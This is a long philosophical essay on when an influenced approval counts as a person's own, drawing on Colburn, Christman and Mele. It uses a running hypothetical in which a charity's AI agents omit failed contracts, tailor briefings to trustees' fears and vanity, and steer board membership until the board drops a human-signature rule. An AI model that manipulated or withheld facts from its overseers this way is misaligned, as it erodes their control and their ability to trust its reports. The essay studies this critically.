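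### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Colburn's condition suggests that an examiner could ask whether an influence could still account for the person's approval if she knew about it. Telling her and seeing whether she changes her mind is a cruder method, because people can find new reasons for a view they would never otherwise have formed. Crisp points out that the cinema's customers could learn about the hidden frames and still want ice cream. They might have other reasons for wanting it, or they might come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case the frames would no longer explain a sincere preference.

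Version A passes easily. The disclosure would mean telling the members that they had seen all the contracts, good and bad, and had changed their minds as a result. Any member could accept that as the explanation of her vote.

In version B the question works better than Dworkin's formula. Colburn's examples involve unconscious mechanisms, but the same reasoning extends to omissions. If the members voted to drop the rule because they had seen hardly any failures, that influence could not survive their learning that the AI agents had left out three. An omission that made no difference to anyone's judgment would survive, so the examiner has no reason to object when the agents leave out hundreds of routine contracts that a board doesn't need to read. She can now say which missing facts mattered without having to prove what the agents intended.

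The two members in Version C differ. The member who thinks of himself as a pioneer could hardly keep citing the example of the boldest charities once he knew that the agents had chosen it to flatter him. The member who dreaded blame for late aid may be harder to classify. If she has come to believe that a good trustee should feel that dread, she might reply that the agents were right to stress delays, and her approval would survive learning that the briefings were tailored to her. But the briefings may also have given her that belief, in which case the examiner would have to disclose that influence too and ask again. The answer therefore depends on how much of the influence the examiner has discovered and disclosed.

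AI systems may be unusually good at the tailoring in version C. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that personalization and fluent conversation make AI assistants more helpful but also leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence. They expect that people may even consult assistants when choosing their goals in life. An assistant consulted in this way would influence the higher-order values that, on Dworkin's 1988 account, a person uses to judge her other desires.

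The question sometimes produces false alarms. A member might abandon a sound view on learning that AI agents had recommended it, because she dislikes taking advice from machines. The influence fails once she knows of it, but the fault lies in her reaction. An examiner therefore has to ask whether the influence failed because it gave her no good reason, and the question was meant to avoid that kind of judgment about reasons.

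People may also agree to covert influence in advance. Colburn mentions someone who has failed to reshape her own character and turns to an expert in covert methods. She knowingly chooses to have the methods used on her, though they are hidden from her. A nervous board might similarly ask the AI agents to help it worry less about delegation, by whatever means they thought best. The members would know, at least roughly, why their worries had faded, and their calm would result partly from a choice they had made openly. It is less clear whether their later vote would be their own, because they agreed to lose their worries but not necessarily to give up the rule.

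Open persuasion by a much stronger arguer is a harder case. Suppose the AI agents tell the board that they want the signature rule dropped, supply the full record, make their case and explain how they chose their arguments. Nothing is covert. The members look for a flaw, find none and vote for the change. Their approval passes Colburn's standard, and there are good reasons to accept that result. People accept arguments from doctors and engineers whom they couldn't defeat in debate, and a rule against being persuaded by better-informed people would make them worse at judging.

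But suppose the agents could have argued just as convincingly for keeping the rule. The members' votes would then depend on which side the agents had taken, and only loosely on the merits. The members' own explanation, that the argument was sound, would be about as informative as the cinema audience's remarks on the taste of ice cream. The examiner could also disclose that the same agents could have convinced them of the opposite. A member who learned this would have good reason to distrust her conviction, though she would know no more about which side was right. So whether the influence survives disclosure depends on whether the examiner discloses only what the agents did or also what they could have done.

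Colburn does not claim that his condition settles such cases. He holds that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so a vote that meets the condition may still not be independent. The newcomers in version D illustrate this, since telling them that the AI agents had suggested them for the board might not change what they think about signatures.

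### Rules that draw a similar line

Lawmakers and AI developers have had to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence, although philosophers have not agreed on one. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Dworkin's list and Crisp's cinema example also include subliminal techniques. However, the Act's recitals also cover techniques that people know about but still cannot resist, which the disclosure question would not rule out.

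The requirement of harm makes the prohibition narrower than a test of endorsement. Even if a regulator decided that the selective briefings in version B were deceptive, it would still have to show that significant harm was at least likely. That might be hard to show if the board had lost control of a charity that was still well run, although the board's approval would be no more its own than if the charity were run badly.

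Anthropic comes closest to the disclosure question. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The influencer asks the question before acting, when it can still prevent the harm. But the answer then depends on the influencer's judgment, and an AI agent that saw nothing wrong with tailoring a briefing to a trustee's fears might be willing to disclose it.

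The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bore more directly on version B. They barred a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and counted concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. Because the ban depends on whose agenda the influence serves, it could also apply to AI agents that argued openly for dropping the signature rule because they wanted more freedom to act. The agents would not be breaking it if they made the same arguments at the board's request.

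## Christman's test of learning how a preference was formed

Dworkin could not say in general which influences subvert a person's reflection and which improve it. John Christman leaves that judgment to the person. Roughly, a preference is her own if she could learn how she came to have it and not object. Christman published one version in 1991 and a substantially different one in 2009, and the two can give opposite results for the same vote.

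In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) defends this reliance on the person's own judgment with a thought experiment. He thinks that for any process a critic says subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Testing for autonomy with a list of forbidden influences, which is how Vice suggests reading Dworkin's condition, would wrongly count her choices as not autonomous. But Christman has to specify what she must know about her past and what state of mind she must be in when she judges it.

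### The conditions of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of the early test. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if all of them hold:

- She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, or would not have.
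- Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Few people watch their desires develop, so the test's result usually depends on what someone would have done if she had paid attention. Christman explains what attending and resisting involve in a companion article, *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991). A person can attend to the development of a desire when she is able to consider a reasonably full description of the reasoning or causes that led to it. She resists if considering that description moves her to try to counteract the process. Christman gives the example of wanting to sleep because he slept too little last night and his coffee has worn off. Knowing this does not help him stay awake, and he would rather go on working, so he does not count the desire as autonomous.

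The factors that inhibit self-reflection include drugs, emotional stress and anything else that clouds a person's normal ability to reflect. Christman requires only that these factors be absent, not that the person also accept her own acceptance, so his condition avoids the regress in Frankfurt's theory. He makes an exception for someone who knowingly exposes herself to such factors, provided she was clear-headed when she chose to. So if the relief charity's nervous board had asked the AI agents to help it worry less, an examiner would consider the members' state of mind when they asked. The condition also distinguishes Christman's view from that of the philosopher Robert Young, who thought it enough that a person could still identify with a desire after learning how her upbringing produced it. Christman objects that intense conditioning could make her keep identifying with the desire even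 after she learned this.

Christman's standard of rationality is low. A person's beliefs must not be obviously inconsistent, and her preferences must be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Her beliefs need not be true or rest on good evidence. One of Christman's reasons is Isaiah Berlin's fear that rulers who define freedom as obedience to reason will bully people in the name of their "real" selves. To abuse a standard internal to the person, a tyrant would have to know more than she does about how her beliefs and desires fit together, which Christman thinks is practically impossible. AI agents that had read everything a trustee had written for years might come closer to knowing this than any ruler he had in mind.

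### Why the process matters

Christman looked at how a desire was formed because he thought that examining a person's attitudes at one time could not reveal thorough conditioning. He imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that a wife should be her husband's humble servant, however unhappy it makes her. She then moves to a place where women have many opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her that she may leave whenever she likes, and she wants to stay. Unlike the wife in Vice's example, she has heard the case for living differently. Nobody restrains her, and her desires may be free of conflict. Christman thinks she lacks freedom because her upbringing never let her reflect on her emerging values in the light of reasonable alternatives.

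Some philosophers try to save structural tests by making them stricter, so that a desire is a person's own if it fits with all her other motives and principles, or with a plan for her whole life. Christman replies that brainwashers could produce this harmony too, by conditioning someone so severely that she goes on developing her life along the lines they set for as long as nobody interferes.

In Christman's early test, a person judges how she came to have a desire, not the desire itself. Many people would have disapproved beforehand of a love they now feel. Under the test, whether that love is their own depends on their attitude to how they fell in love.

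The order of events can also matter. Berlin pointed out that if freedom means being able to do what one wants, a slave could become freer by ceasing to want what her chains prevent. Christman answers with the example of a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it. Chaining the door does not make the monk less free, because he lost interest in leaving before the door was chained. The slave who gave up her wishes because of the chains is still unfree. By the same reasoning, it matters whether the charity's board lost interest in signatures before or after the contracts began to arrive faster than anyone could read them.

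### Objections to the early version

Mele objected that a person can accept how a desire developed and later be its victim. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) recounts Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. She welcomed the process at the time, so by Christman's 1991 conditions the desire is still autonomous. A board member could be in a similar position if she deliberately learned to rely on the AI agents and then could not shake off a trust she no longer approved of.

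Mele also noticed that Christman required rationality only in the person's reflection on how a desire developed, so she could still be irrational about it now. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that his focus on desires had been too narrow and extended the account to values, character traits and tendencies.

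### The conditions of 2009

Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains the later test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions. They apply to a characteristic of a person, by which Christman means one of the basic values or commitments that organize her life. Two of them concern competence:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on the characteristic, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities.
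2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.

The other three concern authenticity and together describe one imagined situation:

3. Suppose that she reflected critically on the characteristic, at length and under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
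5. No reflection-distorting factors would constrain this reflection.

Christman offers the five conditions together as generally sufficient for autonomy, so a characteristic that meets them all would generally count as the person's own. This claim is more ambitious than Colburn's, which is only that his condition is necessary.

Christman's earlier essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* gives the clearest illustration. It describes a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow the cause, her autonomy was in doubt all along. The example also helps explain why Christman, like Vice, thinks the ability to reflect is not enough, since a person may go on acting on traits that she would reject at once if she examined them.

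In Christman's 1991 test, the person judges the process that formed her trait, while in his later test she judges the trait itself in light of that history. Christman says that someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the way she turned out. The two tests can therefore give different results. Suppose a board member learns that the AI agents exploited her dread of being blamed for late aid. She is furious with them and would have stopped them if she had noticed, but she has come to believe that delays really are the charity's worst failing. By the 1991 conditions her preference is not her own, because she would have resisted the process, but by the later conditions it may well be, because she does not want to give it up.

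The later test also handles Alice better. She now wants to be rid of her craving, and Christman holds that an autonomous person must be able to change the characteristics she feels alienated from.

### From identification to non-alienation

Christman dropped identification because critics had found Dworkin's early formula ambiguous. Identifying with a trait could mean merely acknowledging it, which is too weak a requirement, or approving of it wholeheartedly, which is too strong because everybody has some inner conflict. Christman thinks that an ironic acceptance of such conflict may be healthy. He requires instead that the person not be alienated from the trait. An alienated person feels constricted by a trait, as though by an external force, and wants to repudiate it and resist its effects. A person who has mixed feelings about a trait but does not want to repudiate it is not alienated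 from it.

A political reason for setting the requirement at this level is that a very demanding test would deprive many people of protection from paternalism and of a say in public decisions. Schnieder (2012), in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption*, quotes Christman's requirement that autonomy be "attainable by a wide variety of types of people".

Non-alienation also removes the advantage that Frankfurt's test gave to version C, where tailored briefings soothe the members' doubts. On Christman's view, a conscientious member's doubts in version A do not count against her, since she can have them without wanting to disown her vote.

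### Who does the reflecting

Weimer reads the later test as counterfactual and no longer strictly historical. Whether a value is a person's own now depends on how she would respond to an imagined situation, which her present psychology determines. Her past matters only as something she would learn about. Weimer thinks that this test, unlike Mele's, will therefore have trouble telling apart two people with identical minds when one of them got hers from brainwashers, because she would judge her history by the values they gave her.

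A reviewer of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds merely hypothetical reflection too weak a requirement. Someone could live her whole life dogmatically, without ever reflecting, and still be fully autonomous as long as she would not have been alienated had she reflected. This objection matters less for endorsements, which by definition involve some actual thought. The reviewer's other objection, which does apply to endorsements, is that Christman wants people to speak for themselves in politics, but if the reflection is only imagined, someone else has to imagine it and can then decide for a person whether her commitments are really hers.

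Quante develops the same worry. An onlooker needs some standard for predicting how a person would respond on reflection. If the standard is the person's own psychology, whatever kept her from objecting in reality will also keep her from objecting in the imagined case. If it is a general assumption about what people normally want, her own biography, which Christman wanted to take seriously, no longer matters. An examiner who says that any trustee would be appalled by the briefings in version C is relying on such an assumption, and she may be wrong about the particular trustee she is examining.

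Quante also finds that Christman wavers between ruling out all alienation and ruling out only deep alienation. In Quante's terms, someone who merely rejects a trait is alienated from it, while deep alienation destroys her integrity and her capacity to act. If any alienation defeats autonomy, Christman's test is about as demanding as the one he wanted to replace. If only deep alienation does, as Christman sometimes says, the test excludes little more than breakdowns, and a trustee who regretted her vote but was not deeply troubled by it would pass. Quante counts six possible results of self-evaluation: a person can approve of a trait mildly or wholeheartedly, reject it mildly or deeply, judge it neutral, or suspend judgment. He objects that Christman focuses on the extremes and gives no criterion for the cases in between, where most people are.

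Quante goes further and denies that rejecting a trait shows a lack of autonomy. Someone who examines a trait and decides against it has exercised her capacity for critical self-evaluation, which he thinks is what matters. This is a good point about people, but it is less useful for judging votes. A member who disowns her vote of month 18 may be governing herself very well when she does so, but outsiders would still be wrong to keep citing the vote as her considered approval.

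### Autonomous until someone raises a doubt

Quante thinks philosophers should stop looking for a complete set of conditions for autonomy, because nobody can be sure of having listed everything that might undermine it. He proposes a *default-and-challenge* model, in which people normally count as autonomous without having to pass a test. Others can challenge this status in a particular case if they have sufficient reasons for doubt, but a general sceptical worry is not enough. The task of philosophy and the empirical sciences is to identify the circumstances that justify such challenges. On this model, recognizing one another's autonomy is "ultimately based on trust".

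This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to disqualify an endorsement, which guards against officials who would like to dismiss inconvenient approvals. The board's vote would stand until someone gave a specific reason to doubt it. The fact that the AI agents wrote the briefings might not be enough, but three missing contracts would be a much better reason, as would evidence that each member had received a different version of the facts.

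In version B, however, the people with a motive to challenge the vote do not know about the missing contracts, and the AI agents that do know wrote the briefings. An organization that controls the evidence against an endorsement can protect the endorsement by withholding it. Quante's default assumes normal circumstances, and one could argue that a board with a single source of information is not in them. But if that argument succeeded, the default would fail for most boards that rely on AI agents, including the one in version A.

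### The charity's board under the later conditions

In all four versions the members seem to meet the two competence conditions, since they can act on their values and think critically about them. The imagined reflection is the difficult part. An examiner could try to have the members actually reflect by telling them how they came to vote as they did. A preference about signatures is hardly one of the values that organize someone's life, so the examiner would do better to ask about the commitment behind the vote, such as a member's belief that speed matters more than human control. The 1993 extension would also let her ask about the preference itself.

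The history in version A consists of the contracts, the briefings and the members' own discussions. The AI agents could describe it, but an auditor would have to check their description against the contract files before anyone could rely on it. Most members would probably accept what they learned. But one might dislike finding that she had told everyone she had come to trust the system when really she was relieved to get her evenings back. If she wanted to disown her vote for that reason, the later test could disqualify it, even though the AI agents had done nothing wrong.

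For version B, the description has to include the three failed contracts and the fact that the briefings left them out. The agents are poor candidates for writing it, because they made the omission. An outside auditor with access to payments could write it, or a supplier or partner charity that remembered the failures. A member who heard it might say, "I trusted the agents because I had only ever seen them succeed." She would be complaining about her information, and she need not be alienated. She may still value speed as much as before, feel no external force in herself, and vote the other way next time. The non-alienation condition therefore fits version B badly, even though her vote rested on a misleading record. Christman's earlier essay offers some help, because it lists access to minimally accurate information among the conditions of competence. The five conditions of 2009 do not mention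 such access, but Christman admits that their account of competence is incomplete.

In version C, the members could learn part of how their preferences were formed by comparing their five briefings. To learn why the agents had chosen each passage, they would also need the agents' internal records, or an investigator able to reconstruct them. The member who had read mostly about delays might say, "They found out what frightened me and kept pressing on it, and I don't want that fear deciding how I vote." This is what Christman means by alienation. The member who had enjoyed being a pioneer might instead be embarrassed and say that he had been voting for a flattering picture of himself. That embarrassment may not amount to deep alienation, so whether his vote counts depends on the ambiguity that Quante found. If the briefings have changed the values a member uses to judge them, she may learn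 exactly how they influenced her and still repudiate nothing.

In version D, the relevant history belongs to no single member. Someone would have to explain why the two sceptics left, who proposed their successors and on what grounds, and the people best placed to do so may be the two who left. A newcomer could hear all this and reply, "I have thought signatures were a waste of time for twenty years, and I still do." His preference easily passes Christman's test. He might also dislike how he came to have a vote, but that is an objection to his seat on the board, not to his preference about signatures. Christman says his account of autonomy applies principally to individuals. The members in version D could all meet the five conditions even though the AI agents had chosen who would vote.

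Christman designed the later test for citizens, and he accepts that it doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. He distinguishes two reasons for letting a person speak for herself. She may know best what she values, or she may be the one entitled to speak for her values, even if she misreads her own motives. Christman thinks political legitimacy rests mainly on this entitlement, and the board's legal authority to drop the rule can too. But outsiders who treat the vote as evidence that the charity has served its principals well need the members to be right about why they approve, and the test doesn't establish that.

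### How much history is enough

The third condition depends heavily on the word "adequately," which Christman does not define there. His 1991 article allows a person to use any level of description that she can understand and that is not patently inconsistent with a verifiably true description at a deeper level. This standard is too permissive for version B. "Each month you read an accurate briefing and became more confident" is true, is easy to understand and does not contradict the fact that three contracts were missing. A member who reflected on that description would find nothing to repudiate.

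A member's reaction may also depend on which true description of the history she hears. An examiner could tell the anxious member that the AI agents exploited her fear, or that they led with the subject she had asked about most often, and both could be accurate. Christman's requirement that reflection be sustained and occur under a variety of conditions helps somewhat. The examiner could have different people describe the history in their own ways, and ask the member again after a few months. This would filter out anger on the day of the disclosure, or a passing dislike of taking advice from machines. But whoever chose the descriptions would also be influencing the member, and if the AI agents wrote them, they would amount to more briefings.

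It is just as hard to say what counts as a reflection-distorting factor. Christman's examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her opportunities to ask questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. He says such factors guarantee a particular result. Skilful briefings seldom do, and briefings that won a member's approval nine times out of ten would still fall short of this standard. He also says that the condition needs refining, because everyone's reflection is systematically distorted, and formal models of preference change have the same weakness.

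A person's conscience can also distort their reflection. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to another woman. Because of his Christian upbringing, Jude tells himself that he feels only friendly concern for a relative, and he becomes alienated from the emotion that Christman considers most truly his. An examiner who trusted Jude's reflection would conclude that his love was not his own. To avoid that, she would have to count his upbringing as a distorting factor, though a similar upbringing has given many people values they would never disown.

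The example of a limiting education is closest to the charity's situation, because for eighteen months the board has learned about its organization almost entirely from the AI agents. If that dependence limits the members as a narrow education would, their reflection is distorted even in version A, where the briefings were complete and accurate. If it does not, the members in version C may count as reflecting freely when they decide, after hearing everything, that the AI agents were right about them.

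## Mele's test of bypassed judgment

In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth cares more about other things and has spent years thinking through her reasons. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so without telling either woman he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase all her competing values. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal.

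Alfred Mele used the case of Ann and Beth in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) to argue that a person's autonomy depends on her past. He retold it in a 2006 book, and Cyr adapts that version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to work is her own and that Beth's is not. But their present attitudes are the same in the relevant respects, so Beth meets any structural condition that Ann meets. Weimer argues that if the verdicts on them should differ, only a theory that considers how their attitudes arose can explain why.

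### Replies on behalf of the structural view

A structural theorist can accept that Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's are. Weimer attributes this position to Frankfurt, who denies that the origins of a wholehearted commitment matter. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends a similar view of moral responsibility, on which it is largely irrelevant how a person acquired her values. The paper grants that the manipulators in such stories wrong their victims. This may explain why the story is disturbing, since the dean has treated Beth terribly whether or not her new values are her own.

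That may be the right answer if the question is whether to blame or praise Beth for what she does next, but it is much less convincing when someone relies on her approval. If the dean cited Beth's enthusiasm as evidence that his department treats its staff well, nobody who knew the story would accept that evidence.

Other structural theorists look for a present difference between the two women. David Shoemaker suggests that a victim of mind control cannot critically reflect on the implanted attitudes and change them. This would deal with crude implants, such as a compulsion the victim cannot think about. Weimer replies that a manipulator can leave the victim's capacity for reflection intact and make the implanted values central to her identity, so that she judges the rest of her life by them and rarely judges the values themselves. Ann presumably treats her own deepest values in the same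 way, so the two women may not differ in self-control.

Cyr takes a middle position, on which history cannot by itself remove responsibility but can reduce it. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be, because Beth had no control over acquiring the values that led her to do it. Cyr compares this to the way audiences soften towards a villain when they learn about his past. A similar view of endorsements would let outsiders give an influenced approval some weight instead of all or none. But they would still need to know the person's history to judge how much control she had over forming her values.

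Psychological twins such as Ann and Beth also illustrate Weimer's objection to Christman's later test, since they have different histories but would judge them by the same values. Suppose Ann would not mind learning that the dean had brainwashed her, because she thinks philosophy is worth the hours however she came to love it. Then Beth will not mind learning that he did brainwash her. The test protects Beth only if the values the dean gave her happen to include a strong objection to brainwashing.

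### Bypassing and being unable to shed a value

Mele's own condition concerns what happened to Beth, not what she would say about it. On the theory in *Autonomous Agents*, as Weimer sets it out, a person doesn't possess a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it. Mele marks the word with an asterisk because he means a special kind of compulsion, which is present when two things are true:

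1. The person came to have the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. As a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed the value.

The relevant capacities include assessing and revising one's values rationally, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. They may be fairly modest. A person is *practically unable* to shed a value if her psychological make-up keeps her from bringing about the conditions that would let her give it up, and those conditions will not arise on their own. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities by changing her values without giving her reasons to consider. They also erased the values that might have led her to object, so she is probably unable to shed the new ones.

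Mele needs both parts because people often cannot give up values that are plainly their own. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have declared that he could do no other than stand by his beliefs. Luther had reached those beliefs through years of study. A devoted father may likewise be unable to stop caring about his children. Bypassing alone is not enough either. The cinema audience that wants ice cream because of hidden advertisements has acquired a desire without using its judgment, but most people could drop that desire easily. Colburn would say the covert influence makes the desire not their own, while Mele's condition does not disqualify it.

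Weimer records two limits that Mele places on the condition. First, bypassing does not count if the person arranged it or did it to herself, so someone who pays a hypnotist to remove her fear of flying is not compelled to be calm on aeroplanes. Second, a person is not compelled if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value. If Beth had always wished she were more single-minded, the brainwashers' work might not count as compulsion. Mele excludes supporting attitudes that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing the person did not ask for, because otherwise a manipulator could escape the condition by implanting a value together with a reason to welcome it.

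The condition can rule out a preference but cannot establish that it is a person's own, since compulsion is only one way a value can fail to be one's own. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, comes closer to a test that could establish this by defining authentic values as those with a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. But applying this definition requires knowing which influences are manipulative, a question Dworkin could not answer in general.

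Mele has since stated a similar but narrower condition for moral responsibility. In the version Mele quotes in 2025, the agent has long had values, for which he is responsible, that kept him from even wanting to perform a certain kind of action. Manipulators then change those values suddenly and radically, without his consent, so that the action attracts him. Either he can no longer bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of other values the manipulators gave him. Someone who meets this whole description is not responsible for the action. The condition is easy to accept because it is so narrow, but few real cases of influence are so sudden or so complete.

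### Keeping a preference

A person can also lose control of a preference after acquiring it properly, as did Alice, the addiction specialist who made herself dependent on heroin and later could not stop wanting it. To deal with her case, Mele proposed in 1993 that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Alice rationally judges that it would be best to shed her craving but can't, so by this condition it is no longer her own.

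Weimer points out that Mele left this condition out of his full 1995 theory. Alice planned her addiction carefully, so nothing bypassed her capacities, and the theory gives no grounds for disqualifying her craving. But Mele discusses Alice in the same book and thinks she does not possess the desire autonomously, so the theory is incomplete by his own standards.

Weimer argues that restoring the 1993 condition would not be enough, and imagines another addict, who has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment. She could give up heroin if she decided to, but her addiction keeps her from ever considering whether to stop. If she tried to consider it, she would either lose concentration or wrongly conclude that she had everything under control. She meets the 1993 condition only because she never judges that she ought to quit, and she is as much a victim of her craving as Alice is.

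To cover her case, Weimer borrows from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks that an autonomous person must stay disposed to review her plan of life if disturbing or unexpected evidence turns up. Under Weimer's combined condition, a person maintains a preference autonomously only if she is willing and able to review it rationally when such evidence turns up, and able to give it up if she concludes that she should. Luther can pass this test even though he could not have recanted on the day of his hearing. But if he had seen reliable evidence the night before that a rebellious translator had inserted the passages on which his views depended, and could not take it seriously, there would be reason to doubt that he still governed his own beliefs.

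A person can meet this condition without constantly re-examining her preferences. Weimer allows her to run on "auto pilot" for long periods as long as she would notice a reason to stop. What counts as a reason depends on what she has already considered. Luther could ignore an argument for indulgences that he had rejected years before, while a less learned reformer hearing it for the first time might need to reconsider.

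Arneson would let each person decide how much contrary evidence should prompt a review. Weimer tests this with a version of Alice's story in which she decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to, because she trusts his judgment more than her own while she is taking heroin. Evidence that he had become an addict himself, or planned to use her addiction against her in a custody battle, would call for a review of that arrangement. Weimer argues that evidence about the danger of heroin should prompt a review of the craving too, whatever she arranged with him.

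The relief charity's board could easily make a similar arrangement, agreeing to reconsider the signature rule only if the AI agents advised it, because the agents know the contracts best. Suppose that in version B, where the briefings left out three failed contracts, a supplier tells the board about the failures in month 24. By Weimer's standard, the members should reconsider the rule without waiting for the agents' advice. If they dismiss the supplier because they assume the agents would have told them, they have stopped maintaining their preference autonomously, however they acquired it.

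An examiner can use this condition without reconstructing the past eighteen months. She can show the members the missing contracts, watch what they do, and repeat the exercise every year. But Weimer admits that a brainwashed person might pass, and so treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient. The condition also depends on evidence becoming available, and in version B the AI agents control most of the evidence, so members who are willing to think again might never have reason to.

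Weimer also thinks autonomy includes being able to act on one's preferences. Mele describes a paralysed soldier who can think clearly about how to live but can't move or communicate. Weimer holds that the soldier has lost much of his autonomy, while Christman would say he has lost freedom. Which term is used makes little difference to anyone who relies on the board's continuing approval. If the charity came to depend on contracts that no human could sign in time, the members might regret their vote and be unable to reverse it, so an absence of complaints would be poor evidence that they still approved.

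### Agents with no past

Many objections to historical conditions involve imaginary people with no history, whom David Zimmerman calls "instant agents". Mele's own example is Athena, who appears from nowhere with a full set of beliefs and values. Mele supposes that she could give up any of her values at will, and he sees no reason she could not possess them autonomously. On Donald Davidson's view of meaning, however, a being who appeared this way would have no thoughts. Mele therefore also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give the complete psychology of an ordinary person. A minuteling lives for at most a minute after waking, and Mele takes no position on whether it is responsible for what it decides in that time.

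These cases are a problem for any theory on which a person must have helped to form her values in order to own them. They also raise the question of why Beth's history should count against her owning her values, since Athena did nothing to form hers either. Mele answers that his requirement is negative. Beth's history counts against her because manipulators overrode values she had worked to develop, whereas Athena had no earlier values to override.

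Small children present a more realistic version of the problem. Michael McKenna, in a passage that Mele quotes, says that the values children start with are "just dumb luck", so how they acquired them can't affect whether they are slightly responsible for their first moral acts. Cyr extends this into an argument against all historical conditions. Everyone's first values are a matter of luck, but people can be responsible for acting on them, unless nobody is ever responsible for anything. Cyr sees no relevant difference between those people and someone like Beth, and concludes that she can be responsible too.

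Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a kind little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions. Overnight, manipulators replace Mickey's values with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks that blaming him would be unfair. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, which gave him some control over his values, though less than responsibility requires. The new values were also very different from the old ones, and without the new ones he would have been very unlikely to do anything nasty.

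This reply is good, but it works only because Mickey had other values to lose. Suppose a trustee had never thought about human signatures before she joined the charity's board, and learned about contracts entirely from the AI agents' briefings. She would have had no view for the agents to override. In that respect she would be closer to Athena than to Beth, and an examiner looking for a reversal of long-held values would find nothing wrong.

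### Influence that works through a person's reasoning

Unlike brainwashers, most manipulators make use of their victims' reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of manipulation lists tactics such as exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making someone feel guilty for preferring another, and putting her in an emotional state that makes the choice seem more appropriate than it is. A person who falls for exaggerated advantages still weighs them herself. If such influence continues long enough, it might change her values as thoroughly as the dean's brainwashers changed Beth's, without bypassing her capacity to assess them.

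That is roughly what happens in version C, where the AI agents tailored the briefings to each board member's fears and vanity. The members read the briefings, argued about them and voted for reasons they could state, so their capacities seem to have been involved. They are also not practically unable to change their minds, since a member who saw the complete record in month 19 might want the signature rule back the same evening. So neither half of Mele's condition clearly applies.

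Even if an examiner decided that the briefings had bypassed the members' judgment, Mele's test would probably not count the resulting values as compelled, because it exempts values that a person's existing attitudes would support. The member who had always dreaded blame for late aid already had a motive to welcome faster contracts, and the member who thought of himself as a pioneer had a motive to welcome bold ones. The agents chose their material to match these attitudes, so the better they understood a member, the more likely it is that the exemption would apply. The change was also gradual, so it would not meet Mele's later condition on responsibility, which requires a sudden change.

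Mele could reply that the capacities he means include informed reflection, which slanted briefings prevent. This is his best reply, because the members in version C did not know why each of them was reading about different things. But depriving someone's judgment of information is different from bypassing it. If poor information counted as bypassing, the examiner would have to decide which missing facts were important enough, and Mele's condition would have the same difficulty that Dworkin's had in version B.

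An examiner could instead consider what the AI agents were doing. They chose whatever would persuade each member, and might have chosen differently if the truth had been just as persuasive. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* distinguishes theories that explain manipulation in terms of bypassing from theories that focus on the manipulator. A theory about the manipulator fits version C better. But whether a member's preference is her own would then depend on facts about the agents, even if a careless human secretary could have produced the same briefings by accident and changed the member's mind in exactly the same way.

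### What ordinary people judge

The argument from twins relies on a widely shared reaction to Beth's case, and psychologists and philosophers have tested how people react to similar stories. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, asked which feature of these stories makes the victim seem unfree. Some philosophers say the victim seems unfree because outside forces determined his values, which would also be true of everyone if prior causes made all events inevitable. Others point to damage to his ability to judge and choose.

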